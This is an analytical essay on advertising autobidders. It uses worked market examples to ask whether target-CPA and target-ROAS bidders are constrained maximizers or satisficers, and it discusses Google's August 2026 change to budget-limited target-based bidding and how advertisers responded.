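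We saw that anyone's choices can be written as maximization, so the useful test is whether the agent always gains from more of the thing at issue. This bidder always gains from more conversions, so by the definitions used here it is a constrained maximizer, not a satisficer.

A low average cost, by contrast, does not count toward the bidder's objective in itself. With a $10 target, 400 conversions at an average of $10 score the same as 400 at $7. Lower prices help only by leaving room under the target to buy more conversions. In this narrow respect, the bidder does treat an average of $10 as good enough, as engineers do when they "satisfice" a running time by accepting any that is fast enough.

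JD.com's training method has both features. In Yuan and colleagues' formula for a strict target CPA, a simulated campaign's reward is its number of conversions, multiplied by (target ÷ actual CPA)<sup>β</sup> if it exceeds the target. In the example market, 200 conversions at an average of $6 earn a reward of 200, and 400 at the $10 target earn 400, so there is no bonus for the lower average. Buying all 500 at $12 earns about 347 if β is 2, but about 417 if β is 1. The penalty therefore has to be steep enough, or the training will reward the bidder for missing its target.

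### The same result for target ROAS

For a target-ROAS bidder, let v be the expected conversion value from winning an auction, in dollars, and R the target return. The bidder maximizes the total v of the auctions it wins, while keeping their total cost no higher than that total v divided by R. The same steps give a bid of (1/R + 1/a) × v when the budget doesn't limit spending. The multiplier a is now the extra conversion value the bidder could get if this cost limit were one dollar higher.

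Suppose every conversion in the example market is worth $40 and the target is 400%. The bidder may spend a quarter of the value it gets, so it buys the same 400 conversions, worth $16,000, for $4,000. With a = 5, its highest bid is 45 cents (25 + 20) per dollar of expected value, or $18 for a $40 conversion, as before.

If sales differ in value, the bidder would give up three $20 sales for one $80 sale at the same total cost. But the objective is still linear, so the 16,001st dollar of value adds as much to it as the first.

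Li, Yang and colleagues state the target as a return on *investment*, which subtracts the cost before dividing by it, so a 400% ROAS is a 300% return on investment.

### The objection from a highest bid

A bidder that never bids more than $18 per expected conversion will pass up every conversion at $20, but this doesn't show that its goal is bounded. The $18 limits what it will pay for a conversion, not how many it tries to get. In the same way, a record collector who never pays more than $50 for a record may still want every record ever made.

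The bidder has a highest bid only because slack used on one conversion can't be used on others. Buying a conversion at $20 would use up $10 of slack, which is enough for one and two-thirds conversions at $16, so the bidder gets more conversions in total by refusing it. If the advertiser raised the target to $13, the bidder could buy all 500 conversions at an average of $12 and still have slack left over. Extra slack would then add no conversions, so a would be zero and there would be no highest bid.

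A conversion that costs $10 or less never uses up slack, so the bidder will buy it as long as the budget lasts, however many conversions it already has.

A second bidder might have the same target but aim for only 400 conversions. In the example market, both bidders buy the same 400 at the same prices, so the advertiser could not tell from the results which one it was using. They behave differently if each is offered one more conversion for free. The second bidder gains nothing from it. The constrained maximizer takes it, which creates $10 of new slack, and then buys another conversion at $20. It now has 402 conversions for $4,020, an average of exactly $10.

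## A limit on price and a ceiling on volume

A constraint limits how an agent may pursue its goal, while a ceiling limits how much of the goal the agent wants. A child who is still hungry but allowed only two biscuits stops at two, and so does a child who is full after two. If their parents then offer a third, only the first child takes it.

*Ends and Means in Planning* similarly distinguishes an end, the state of affairs a planner is trying to bring about, from limiting conditions, which rule out some ways of reaching it. A $10 target CPA works like a limiting condition. It rules out every set of purchases that averages more than $10 per conversion, but no number of conversions counts as enough. With a volume ceiling, the agent wants no more conversions once it reaches the ceiling.

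Not every limit on volume is a ceiling. A shop with 400 pairs of boots in stock might forbid its bidder to buy more than 400 conversions. A bidder that maximizes conversions would stop at 400, then start buying again once the shop restocked and lifted the rule. It would still be a constrained maximizer, with one more constraint. To classify a limit that has stopped an agent, we have to ask whether the agent would continue if the limit were removed.

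### Two bidders with the same purchases

Suppose one bidder maximizes conversions subject to a $10 target CPA, as in the standard definition. Another, the fixed-volume bidder, minimizes the cost of getting 400 conversions. In the example market, both buy the cheapest 400 for $4,000. The advertiser couldn't tell the two bidders apart even from a record of the bids, since both could bid up to $18 per expected conversion and win exactly those 400.

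Now suppose a rival stops advertising, and another 100 conversions come on sale at $4.

| Price of each conversion | On sale | Target-CPA bidder buys | Fixed-volume bidder buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| $8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $16 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $20 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 560 for $5,600 | 400 for $2,800 |

Each new conversion costs $6 less than the target, so the target-CPA bidder gains $600 of slack. A $20 conversion uses $10 of slack, so the bidder buys 60 of them. Cheaper supply therefore raises the most it pays for a conversion from $16 to $20. The fixed-volume bidder no longer needs the 100 conversions at $16, so the most it pays falls to $12 and its average falls to $7.

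The bidders also behave differently if supply shrinks. Without any $4 conversions, the target-CPA bidder can buy only 200 conversions, a hundred at $8 and a hundred at $12, for $2,000. The fixed-volume bidder buys all 400 that remain for $5,600, an average of $14 each.

In the original market, the advertiser can get more conversions from the target-CPA bidder by raising its target from $10 to $12, which lets it buy all 500 for $6,000. The fixed-volume bidder has no CPA target to raise. Even if the advertiser had also told it to keep its average cost per conversion within $10, raising that limit to $12 wouldn't change its purchase of 400 conversions for $4,000.

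This second test can mislead. A target-CPA bidder with a $4,000 budget would also stay at 400 conversions after the target rose, because it would have no money left. And once the target is above $12, the example market has no more conversions to buy. So unchanged volume is evidence of a ceiling only if the bidder had money left and more conversions were available. If volume rises, the bidder can't have had a ceiling at the old level.

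This comparison is reasoned from the definitions, since the theorists who model target-CPA bidders don't discuss ceilings in these terms.

### Why a price limit sets no quantity

A target CPA limits only the ratio of cost to conversions, so the spending it allows grows with the number of conversions. Doubling both cost and conversions leaves the ratio unchanged but doubles the amount that counts against a budget.

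Suppose the example market doubles in size, with 200 conversions on sale at each price. With enough budget, the target-CPA bidder doubles its purchases to 800 conversions for $8,000. The fixed-volume bidder still buys 400, but it can now get them all at $4 and $8, for a total of $2,400.

Unless a budget stops it first, the target-CPA bidder stops buying because its marginal cost rises. Marginal cost is the cost of the last and most expensive conversions it buys. In the original market, marginal cost rises from $4 to $20, which pulls the average up more slowly, from $4 to $12. If every conversion cost $9 instead, the average would be $9 at any volume, so the bidder would never reach its $10 limit and would never stop buying. If every conversion cost $11, it would buy none.

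For the target to bind, the marginal cost must rise above it and stay there long enough to use up the slack left by the cheaper conversions.

In practice, marginal cost usually rises enough to stop the bidder. Only so many people search for boots in a day, and after the cheap auctions the bidder has to outbid rivals who are willing to pay more. When supply runs out altogether, we can treat the marginal cost as infinite. The bidder's stopping point therefore changes with the prices it faces.

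### Whether goals and constraints are interchangeable

Herbert Simon thought the line between goals and constraints was much less firm. In 1955, he listed the relationships that determine a person's pay-offs among the "givens" of a choice, along with the options open to that person. He went further in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), arguing that a real decision has to meet a whole set of requirements. People may call one of them the goal, but he thought this choice was largely arbitrary and that it was often more useful to treat the whole set as the goal.

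In many organizations, people can agree on a plan without agreeing on which of its requirements is the goal and which are limits. A factory's production plan has to deliver orders on time, stay within the machines' capacity and avoid excessive cost. The sales manager may think of prompt delivery as the goal and cost as a limit, while the accountant thinks the reverse.

In a later paper, Simon gave the example of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals, with calories kept between two bounds. The fixed-volume bidder has a problem of the same form, with conversions in place of nutrients. We could also reverse the diet problem by fixing the food budget and finding the most protein it can buy.

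Kinnear, Mazumdar and Marbach (2021), in *Real-Time Bidding for Time Constrained Impression Contracts*, describe the corresponding relation in advertising. They study a bidder that has to win a given number of items at the lowest cost, and call this problem "dual" to getting the most value from a given budget. Let C(n) be the lowest cost of buying n conversions. Three kinds of instruction then pick a point on the same cost curve:

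- With a fixed volume, the bidder takes n as given and pays C(n).
- With a fixed budget, it buys the largest n for which C(n) is within the budget.
- With a target CPA, it buys the largest n for which C(n) ÷ n is within the target.

In the original market, C(400) is $4,000, so a volume of 400, a budget of $4,000 and a target of $10 all lead to the same purchases. A change in supply moves the curve, and the three instructions then lead to different points:

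| Market | $10 target | $4,000 budget | 400 conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 for $4,000 | 400 for $4,000 | 400 for $4,000 |
| 100 more at $4 | 560 for $5,600 | 475 for $4,000 | 400 for $2,800 |
| None at $4 | 200 for $2,000 | 320 for $4,000 | 400 for $5,600 |

Simon's claim is right about the original market, where anyone who knew the prices could swap the goal and the constraint without changing any purchase. But the swap works only because we chose the 400 conversions and the $4,000 after solving the problem. To replace "as many conversions as possible" with "at least 400 conversions", the advertiser has to know that 400 is the most the bidder can get. When another 100 come on sale at $4 each, the advertiser would have to raise the number to 560.

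We could also follow Simon more closely and treat the whole set of requirements as the goal, so that the bidder must get at least 400 conversions for at most $4,000. In the original market, only the cheapest 400 conversions meet both requirements. After the new conversions arrive, the bidder could buy 400 for $2,800, 475 for $4,000, or something in between. The requirements don't rank these options. A bidder that takes the first one it finds is a satisficer, while one that looks for the most conversions or the lowest cost is also maximizing or minimizing something.

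Simon allowed that some requirements are more like goals than others. A requirement may be more like a goal because it motivates the decision maker, or because it guides the search for possible actions while the other requirements are used to test the actions found. By the second criterion, the number of conversions is the target-CPA bidder's goal, since its algorithm searches for more conversions and uses the target to decide which purchases are acceptable. Simon was also writing about organizations, whose members may never agree on a single objective, whereas the designers of an autobidder have to specify one.

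Bellman and Zadeh, in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, also treat goals and constraints alike, as classes of options that may have blurred boundaries. Their example of a constraint is that a cost should not be substantially higher than some figure, and their example of a goal is that a quantity should be near another figure. Such goals and constraints are easy to exchange because an option can meet either one, whereas "as many conversions as possible" contains no figure to meet.

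Samuel Eilon's *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making* (1972) offers a more useful classification for the two bidders. Eilon divides methods for handling several goals into optimizing and satisficing, and he counts turning goals into constraints as optimizing. His satisficing methods are mainly norm-setting and interval programming, which works with acceptable ranges.

An advertiser usually wants both many conversions and a low cost. Target-CPA bidding treats cost as a constraint and maximizes conversions, while fixed-volume bidding treats the number of conversions as a constraint and minimizes cost. Both count as optimizing under Eilon's scheme, even though only the fixed-volume bidder has a volume ceiling. He would count the advertiser as satisficing if it set a norm for each goal and accepted any plan that met both, as in the version with at least 400 conversions for at most $4,000.

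Unlike *Shared value economics*, Eilon also classifies goal programming as optimizing. The targets in goal programming resemble aspiration levels, but the planner still searches for the smallest total deviation from them.

The fixed-volume bidder therefore satisfices on volume but not on price. It gains nothing from a 401st conversion, but it will always take a lower price for the 400 it needs.

### Contracts for a fixed number of impressions

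Advertisers sometimes buy a fixed quantity, usually of impressions (single showings of an ad) rather than conversions. Under a guaranteed-delivery contract, a publisher promises to show an ad a certain number of times to a certain audience. *Bidding for Representative Allocations for Display Advertising* (Ghosh, McAfee and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of 10 million impressions to men in California in July 2009. A film studio might want such a contract before a release, when it can't risk finding too few impressions on the open market.

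Strictly speaking, the promised number is a floor. In *SHALE* (2012), a paper on allocating impressions to such contracts, the publisher must deliver *at least* the contracted number. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise mention a guaranteed number of wins as a constraint that a bidder may have. A floor doesn't prevent buying more, so a bidder that maximized conversions and had to get at least 400 would still go on to 560.

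The floor works as a ceiling too when the bidder minimizes cost, because every extra impression costs money and brings no benefit. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* derives the bid for platforms that fill guaranteed contracts through an internal second-price auction:

1. The bidder must win at least G impressions at the lowest total cost.
2. Give each impression it wins a credit of m dollars towards that requirement.
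3. An impression is then worth winning if its price is below m, so the bidder bids m in every auction.
4. Set m so that the bidder wins exactly G impressions.

If the items are conversions and G is 400, any m between $16 and $20, such as $18, works in the original example market. If the market gains 100 conversions at $4, m has to fall to between $12 and $16.

In the guide, the bidder adjusts m during the campaign because it doesn't know the prices in advance. Suppose the contract calls for 1,000 impressions from 10,000 expected auctions, so the bidder should win one auction in ten. If it wins 70 of the next 500 instead of 50, it lowers its bid. If it wins only 30, it bids more. A target-CPA bidder reacts to its average cost instead. On a day when impressions are unusually cheap, the guaranteed-delivery bidder wins too many and lowers its bid, while the target-CPA bidder's average cost falls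 below its target, so it raises its bid.

Kinnear and colleagues describe a bidder working for an intermediary that promises an advertiser a number of impressions by a deadline and buys them at auction. The intermediary must deliver the full number even if prices rise, and it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The researchers give the impressions no value of their own and say that a value can come only from the contract's requirements. The contract sets a clear ceiling on volume, because one more impression is worth nothing once the contract is complete. But the intermediary always profits from a lower cost.

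### When spare money doesn't buy more

A bidder that has to buy a fixed quantity may also aim for an average price. In *Adaptive Bidding for Display Advertising*, Ghosh, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) study an agent that has to win a set number of impressions and wants to spend its whole budget. They argue that a high price can signal quality, since a rival may be bidding high because it knows something about the person who will see the ad. They add that, anecdotally, advertisers prefer to exhaust their budgets.

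Suppose each item in the example market is a block of a thousand impressions, and the agent has $2,000 to win 200 blocks. It wants to pay $10 a block on average. If it knows the prices, it can find its bid as follows:

- A bid just above $8 would win the 200 cheapest blocks, but would use only $1,200.
- A bid just above $16 would win 400 blocks at an average of $10, which is the right average but twice the quantity.
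- The agent therefore bids just above $16 in a randomly chosen half of the auctions. It can expect to win 50 blocks at each of the four lowest prices, for a total of $2,000.

A target-CPA bidder would have used the cheap blocks to pay for more purchases, while this agent uses them to pay for dearer ones.

*Bidding for Representative Allocations* is about how a publisher can bid fairly on an advertiser's behalf. If the publisher filled the contract with the cheapest impressions, the advertiser would tend to get the ones that better-informed buyers didn't want. Ideally, the advertiser would get the same share of the impressions at every price. For 200 of the 500 blocks, that means 40 from each price group, at an average price of $12.

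If the publisher allows an average of only $10, it has to move towards cheaper blocks. The paper looks for the mix closest to the ideal, and one of its measures of closeness is based on squared differences. Applying it to the example market gives the mix in the fourth column below:

| Price of each block | Cheapest 200 | *Adaptive Bidding* | *Representative Allocations* | $10 target, no fixed volume |
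|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| $8 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| $12 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| $16 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| $20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 for $1,200 | 200 for $2,000 | 200 for $2,000 | 400 for $4,000 |

The last three columns all have an average price of $10, so we can't tell from the average whether a bidder has a volume ceiling. If the publisher raised the permitted average to $12, it could deliver the ideal mix. Raising the limit further would change nothing, because this bidder aims to match the ideal mix and would already have done so.

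The agent in *Adaptive Bidding* also differs from a target-CPA bidder when it can't meet both its aims. Suppose it has $4,500 to win 450 blocks, again an average of $10. The cheapest 450 cost $5,000. The agent puts quantity first, so it buys all 450 and overspends, where a target-CPA bidder would stop at 400. (The paper notes that a designer could make the opposite choice.)

One of its algorithms, Guess-Double-Panic, has the same priority while it is learning the prices. It raises its bids in stages to find out what they win. If it starts to overspend before it has learned enough, it enters a "panic" phase, in which it temporarily ignores the budget and aims only for the target number of impressions. In experiments on data derived from a real ad exchange, the algorithm came close to both its impression target and its spending target.

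### Limits that grow with the market

Some limits on volume apply per person. The practical guide describes a campaign that maximizes impressions within a budget while keeping the number each person sees between a lower and an upper limit. As someone sees the ad more often, the bidder lowers its bids for that person. The most impressions the campaign can buy is the upper limit multiplied by the size of the audience, so with a limit of three and an audience of 10,000 people, the maximum is 30,000.

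The advertiser may have set the limit at three showings because it thinks a fourth is useless, in which case the limit reflects a ceiling on what the advertiser wants. For the bidder, the limit is only a constraint. If the advertiser raised it to four and the budget allowed, the bidder would buy more impressions, because every impression adds to its objective.

Google's Target impression share strategy is closer to a ceiling. According to Google's *About Target impression share bidding*, the advertiser chooses a percentage and a position, such as the very first ad on the page. With a target of 65%, Google sets bids to help the ad appear there in 65% of the cases where it could. A campaign that reaches its target has done what the advertiser asked, even if more impressions are available.

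But a target impression share is a ceiling only relative to the size of the market. An advertiser with a 65% target wants 650 impressions if 1,000 are possible and 6,500 if 10,000 are possible. In the example market, an 80% share is 400 items, the same as the fixed-volume bidder's order, but it rises to 480 when 100 more come on sale. At 100%, which Google suggests for searches for the advertiser's own brand, the target isn't a ceiling at all, because the bidder tries to win every auction the campaign can enter.

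The strategy also has a maximum bid per click. Google's *TargetImpressionShare*, a reference page for software developers, calls this a "ceiling", but it is a limit on price. If the advertiser sets it too low, the bidder may fall short of 65%, but its target is still 65%.

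## Whether the target is a cap, a set point or a level that is good enough

An advertiser who sets a $10 target CPA may mean that the average conversion should cost at most $10, that it should cost exactly $10, or that $10 is good enough. Theorists use the first reading. Google's help page describes keeping the average "equal to" the target, which is closer to the second. The third would make the bidder a satisficer about cost, whether or not it maximizes the number of conversions.

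### The readings defined

- Cap: total cost is at most the target times the number of conversions.
- Set point: total cost equals the target times the number of conversions.
- Good-enough level: the bidder accepts any average at or below the target, and neither looks for nor prefers a lower one.

If a bidder with a $10 target CPA gets 200 conversions for $1,200, its average of $6 is within a cap and meets a good-enough level, but it has spent $800 less than a set point would require. A good-enough level describes the bidder's preferences rather than restricting what it may buy, as a cap or set point does, so a bidder could have both a good-enough level and a cap. With a target ROAS, the cap becomes a minimum return, because limiting the cost of each dollar of value sets a floor on the value per dollar spent.

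*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* treats the cap and the set point as two products, "cost cap" and "target CPA". In both, the bidder maximizes conversions within a budget. A cost cap is a strict upper limit on the average cost per conversion. A target CPA lets that average vary within a margin on either side, so a $10 target with a 10% margin allows $9 to $11. The guide then simplifies the problem by requiring an average of exactly $10. Kuaishou's OneBid also belongs with target CPA, because it sets lower and upper limits on the ratio of cost to value.

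A bidder with a margin has no reason to aim for the middle of it. In the example market, a bidder with a large enough budget could buy about 444 conversions at an average of $11, the top of the range. If it had only $2,000, it would get the most conversions, about 222, at an average of $9, the bottom of the range.

The guide's controller holds the average at the target by tracking how far its total spending is above or below what the target allows. Suppose the target is $10 and the controller has bought 50 conversions for $450 by noon. They would have cost $500 at the target, so it is $50 under. It estimates from recent auctions how much each possible bid would spend and how many conversions it would win, then picks the highest bid that would use up the $50 before the campaign ends. If the 50 conversions had cost $550, it would look for a bid that wins conversions for less than $10 until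 it had made up the difference.

### Why the readings coincide when the budget is ample

A cost-cap bidder with money to spare would use up the $50 too, because it is built to maximize conversions and the slack could buy more of them. In the example market it buys 400 conversions for $4,000, an average of exactly $10. A bidder required to average exactly $10 and buy as many conversions as it can buys the same 400.

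When a bidder maximizes conversions, has enough budget and can find more expensive conversions to buy, Google's "equal to" and the theorists' "no more than" describe the same purchases. Nobody can tell from looking at such a campaign whether its target is a cap or a set point.

The last condition can fail. With a $13 target, the bidder can buy all 500 conversions at an average of $12, which leaves it under the target with no more conversions to buy. A cap allows this, but a strict set point would require the bidder to raise its average to $13, and the only way to do that would be to refuse about 56 of the $4 conversions. No advertiser would want that. A bidder that uses one bid per expected conversion couldn't do it anyway, since any bid high enough to win the $20 conversions also wins the $4 ones.

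If the average stays below the target at every bid, the guide's controller finds the bids that leave the smallest gap and uses the highest of them. In this market, among the bids that win anything, that is the one that buys all 500. A practical set point is therefore a little looser than the equation. The bidder bids more to bring a low average up to the target, but it still buys the cheap ones when there is nothing more expensive to buy.

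### Where they part

If the bidder now has a budget of $2,000 and the target is a cap, it buys the cheapest conversions until the money runs out: 100 at $4, 100 at $8 and about 67 at $12. It gets about 267 conversions at an average of $7.50, well below the target.

If the target is a set point, $7.50 is too low. To raise its average to $10, the bidder could enter a random half of the auctions at its usual bid of $18 per expected conversion. It would win about 50 conversions at each of the four lowest prices, or 200 for $2,000. The agent in *Adaptive Bidding* made the same purchases, although it had an order for 200 conversions and this bidder doesn't.

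The half-the-auctions bidder is an illustration, because Google has not published its algorithm. The guide's controller would produce the same result, though. It calculates the remaining budget, but the procedure as printed doesn't use that figure to set the bid. In the example market, it would bid as though it had $4,000 and would run out of money about halfway through the day, with 200 conversions. A cost cap set too high has no effect, but according to the guide, a target CPA set too high can make a bidder pay more than the market requires and use up its budget early.

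In *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, Vallaeys, who runs the advertising-software company Optmyzr, explains the same difference with the example of a colleague sent to buy office snacks with $100 and an instruction to average $2 or less per snack. The colleague finds good snacks at $1 and brings back a hundred. A colleague who tried to stay near $2 might bring back fifty for the same money.

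Once the budget binds, a strict set point leaves the bidder no say over the number of conversions. It has to be the budget divided by the target, here $2,000 ÷ $10. As the guide points out, maximizing conversions at a fixed average is equivalent to maximizing spending. The two bidders therefore react very differently when something changes:

| Change, starting from a $10 target and a $2,000 budget | Cap | Set point |
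|---|---|---|
| None | 267 at $7.50 | 200 at $10 |
| Target raised to $12 | 267 at $7.50 | 167 at $12 |
| Target lowered to $7.50 | 267 at $7.50 | 267 at $7.50 |
| 100 more conversions on sale at $4 | 333 at $6 | 200 at $10 |
| Budget raised to $4,000 | 400 at $10 | 400 at $10 |

The second row gives the clearest test. Raising a cap can never reduce the advertiser's conversions, because everything the old cap allowed is still allowed, whereas raising a set point in a budget-limited campaign does reduce them. In the fourth row, a rival has left the market and made 100 cheap conversions available, but the advertiser with a set point gains nothing.

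The same happens with a target ROAS. If each sale is worth $40 and the target is 400%, the cap bidder gets $10,667 of sales from its $2,000, a return of 533%. The set-point bidder gets $8,000, a return of exactly 400%.

### What Google changed in August 2026

Until August 2026, Google's bidders behaved much like the cap bidder when budgets were limited. Google acknowledged that some budget-limited campaigns were doing better than their targets. According to a Google sales deck slide described by PPC Land, the system automatically lowers its bids when a campaign is budget-constrained to make the budget last, which leads to cheaper conversions. The formula for a bidder with two limits gives the same result, because the target drops out once the budget binds. In the example market, cutting the budget to $2,000 lowers the highest bid from $18 to $12 per expected conversion.

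Google announced in June 2026, in *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth*, that budget-limited campaigns with a target would start to perform closer to that target. Schwartz (2026), in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*, quotes Google's later notice that the rollout began on 17 August and was complete ten days later. In Google's example, a campaign has a $10 target CPA but has been paying $5. If the advertiser does nothing, the campaign will move towards $10. To keep paying about $5, the advertiser has to lower the target to $5, and an advertiser who can afford $7 should enter $7. Google offered a tool for making these adjustments but did not change any advertiser's target itself.

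| Campaigns | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| Search, Shopping, Performance Max, Demand Gen, Travel | New behaviour when limited by budget |
| Display, Hotel | Already had the new behaviour |
| App, Video reach, Video view | Keep the old behaviour |

The change applies to Target CPA, Target ROAS and, in Demand Gen campaigns, Target CPC (cost per click). According to Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*, it doesn't affect campaigns that have enough budget or campaigns that have a total budget for a set period instead of a daily one.

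Several of these details point to a set point. A campaign that pays $5 per conversion already respects a $10 cap, so a bidder with a cap would have no reason to change that cost. The advice to lower the target also makes sense only for a set point, since tightening a cap can't bring more conversions. The bidder in the example market fits Google's account well. With a $2,000 budget, lowering its target from $10 to $7.50 restores the 267 conversions it would have bought under a cap. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, similarly predicted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Video Q&A On August 17 Bidding Update* (2026) that a budget-capped campaign whose target matched its recent average should keep a similar number of conversions. The remark about lower bids in Google's post for software developers also supports this reading.

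Marvin hasn't always described the target in this way. Finn's *7 Things We Learned From Ginny Marvin* reports her saying that a target tells the system what value the advertiser hopes to get and the *maximum* it is willing to spend, which sounds like a cap. In the same interview, she said that after the change the target is "the only lever for efficiency" in budget-limited campaigns. If the budget no longer affects efficiency, the average has to stay near the target at every budget, which makes the target a set point.

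Google says only that campaigns will perform "more consistently" towards their targets and "closer" to them, not that they will match them exactly, so some may still beat them. Vallaeys lists several ways Google could do this, including higher bids, different auctions, a different pace of spending and a different mix of channels. One of his guesses about the design is that it treats the target "more like a setpoint than an inequality guardrail". Higher bids would use up the budget sooner unless the bidder also entered fewer auctions, so the real system probably combines several of these changes.

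### Google's reasons

Google says the old behaviour was confusing and gave unpredictable results when advertisers changed their budgets. The example market bears this out:

| Budget | Cap: conversions | Cap: cost of each extra conversion | Set point: conversions | Set point: cost of each extra conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 175 | $5.71 | 100 | $10 |
| $2,000 | 267 | $10.91 | 200 | $10 |
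| $3,000 | 338 | $14.12 | 300 | $10 |
| $4,000 | 400 | $16.00 | 400 | $10 |

An advertiser who spends $2,000 under a cap pays an average of $7.50 per conversion. Another $1,000 buys 71 conversions, though the advertiser may expect about 133 based on that average. Under a set point, each extra $1,000 buys another 100 conversions, so the advertiser can plan for the effect of a larger budget.

But the set-point bidder buys fewer conversions at every budget below $4,000, and only the same number at $4,000. The extra conversions look cheap because the bidder spreads the expensive ones across all budget levels. An advertiser raising its budget from $1,000 to $4,000 may well value the steadier price, but one who intends to stay at $2,000 loses 67 conversions for no benefit.

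Aaron Levy, an advertising specialist quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns*, described a different kind of unpredictability. In his example, a campaign has a $12 target and an actual CPA of $8, and doubling the budget might raise the CPA to $16. A $16 CPA would miss a $12 target whether the target was a cap or a set point. So Levy's example is about a bidder that overshoots while it adjusts to a new budget, which Google could in principle fix without giving up the cap.

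For advertisers with a fixed budget, Google suggests Maximize conversions or Maximize conversion value if they can accept a return that changes with the budget. Its main help page says these strategies capture the highest volume for a set budget. With $2,000 in the example market, Maximize conversions would buy the 267 conversions at $7.50. This advice implies that a target-based bidder may no longer buy as many conversions as the budget allows, even when those conversions would cost less than the target.

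Maximize conversions is an imperfect substitute because it has no cap. If a rival drove every price up by $10, Maximize conversions would still spend the full $2,000 and get about 133 conversions at an average of $15. A cap bidder with a $10 target would buy none. Before August, an advertiser could combine a budget with a cap and get the most conversions possible within both, and some deliberately set loose targets to take advantage of this. Now they would have to reset the target whenever the market changed.

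### What happened to budget-limited campaigns

The best data come from Smarter Ecommerce (smec), an Austrian company that provides advertising software and services to online retailers. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median budget-limited campaign was beating its ROAS target by about 20% before the change and roughly matching it within three weeks afterward.

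For a campaign with a $10 target CPA, a 20% surplus would mean paying about $8.33 per conversion, so the typical gap was much smaller than in Google's $10 and $5 example. The adjustment was faster than advertisers had expected. Mike Ryan, smec's head of ecommerce insights, had told them not to expect a sudden change on 17 August and to allow 30 to 60 days before judging the results. He and his colleague Christian Scharmüller later concluded that Google had been right about the problem and that the change did what Google said it would, but much more abruptly.

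smec analysed the campaigns it has access to, and retailers are not typical of all advertisers. A median also leaves out how far the other campaigns moved. And there are two ways for a surplus to disappear. A campaign's actual return can fall, or its advertiser can raise the target, which is what Google had been urging advertisers with a surplus to do. A campaign with a return of 480% matches its target if the return falls to 400%, and also if the advertiser raises the target from 400% to 480%.

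Click prices help separate these explanations, because an advertiser who raised the target to match the old return would not expect to pay more per click. Schwartz (2026), in *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*, reproduces an earlier smec chart in which the median click price rose after the change in budget-limited campaigns but not in others. Rijo reports that one British homeware retailer's price per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. So in at least some campaigns, the bidder started buying more expensive clicks.

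Ryan added that budget-limited campaigns had given up a large pool of cheap clicks, which other advertisers could now buy. The half-the-auctions bidder also gives up cheap traffic. It buys 50 conversions at $16 that the cap bidder didn't buy, and leaves behind 50 at $4 and 50 at $8 that the cap bidder did. If campaigns with ample budgets picked up the cheap clicks, their own prices fell, and the gap between the two groups overstates how much the budget-limited campaigns' prices rose.

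*Google's Smart Bidding Change*, by Ryan and Scharmüller, describes smec's analysis of thousands of campaigns before the change. Campaigns with more monthly conversions were less likely to fall short of their ROAS targets, but the share that beat their targets stayed at 20 to 25% regardless of conversion volume. Ryan and Scharmüller attribute this to conservative bidding. A limited budget would also explain why more data doesn't remove the surplus, since a cap bidder with perfect predictions would still beat its target if its budget ran out before its ROAS fell to the target.

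### The argument over efficiency

Many advertisers objected before the change took effect. Search Engine Journal quotes Kirk Williams asking whether Google was building the system to "choose to be dumber when limited by budget". He saw no reason for it to stop getting conversions below the target if it already could. Ryan replied that the old system had been too cautious, keeping to the safest auctions when others would also have met the target.

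Ryan's reply works only for a campaign that has money left, because one that has already spent its budget can enter more expensive auctions only by giving up cheaper ones. Ryan made this point on his podcast in July. He and Scharmüller thought a bidder with a fixed budget could bring a return of ten down to five only by buying clicks that are less likely to lead to a valuable sale or by paying more for each click. Ryan called this deliberately looking for less efficient conversions, though he accepted that Google doesn't owe a return of ten to an advertiser who asked for five.

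Jack Carr complained that a tight budget had always been a way to make a campaign more efficient, and that Google was taking it away. Marvin answered that Google was not telling anyone to spend more, and that the change would not alter spending in campaigns already limited by their budgets. If such a campaign still spends $1,000 but its CPA rises from $5 to $10, its conversions fall from 200 to 100.

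Kristen Kelleher asked whether campaigns would end up with worse traffic. Marvin said that the system would look for as many conversions as possible at the target, as it already did in campaigns with ample budgets. Google's sales slide describes budget-limited campaigns as missing "high quality demand". That would be a good reason to pay more if the costlier conversions were worth more. But a target-CPA bidder counts every conversion equally, so by its measure the conversions it missed were more expensive but no more valuable.

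Other advertisers doubted Google's account of the problem. Joey Bidner, a freelance campaign manager, rejected the idea that anyone had been frustrated and confused when scaling campaigns, PPC Land reports. Julie Friedman Bacchini noticed that nearly every section of Google's documentation ended by suggesting a bigger budget, which doesn't help advertisers who can't afford one. But Craig Graham welcomed the change because he thought a campaign's results should match its target.

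Williams treats a target as a cap, while Graham treats it as a set point. So when a campaign with a $10 target pays $5 per acquisition, Williams thinks it is performing unusually well and Graham thinks it is off target.

### Does the bidder satisfice on cost?

None of these people uses the word "satisficing", but their dispute suggests an argument that the bidder is a satisficer. Google's example campaign could get conversions at $5, and after August its bidder accepts $10. If we judge the bidder by cost, $10 seems to be its aspiration level. This argument and the replies below are inferred from the definitions.

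With an ample budget, the bidder accepts a higher average cost per conversion to get more conversions. In the example market, it could stop at 200 conversions with an average cost of $6, but it goes on to 400 with an average of $10 to get the other 200. Cost still counts in this trade, as it does when someone pays more per night to stay in a city for a festival.

The bidder also keeps buying cheaper conversions after its average cost reaches $10. When another 100 conversions became available at $4 each, it bought them all and used the slack to buy 60 more at $20 each. Its average stayed at $10, so an advertiser who looked only at the average would think it had ignored the $4 conversions. A satisficer that had reached its aspiration level for cost would not have needed the saving.

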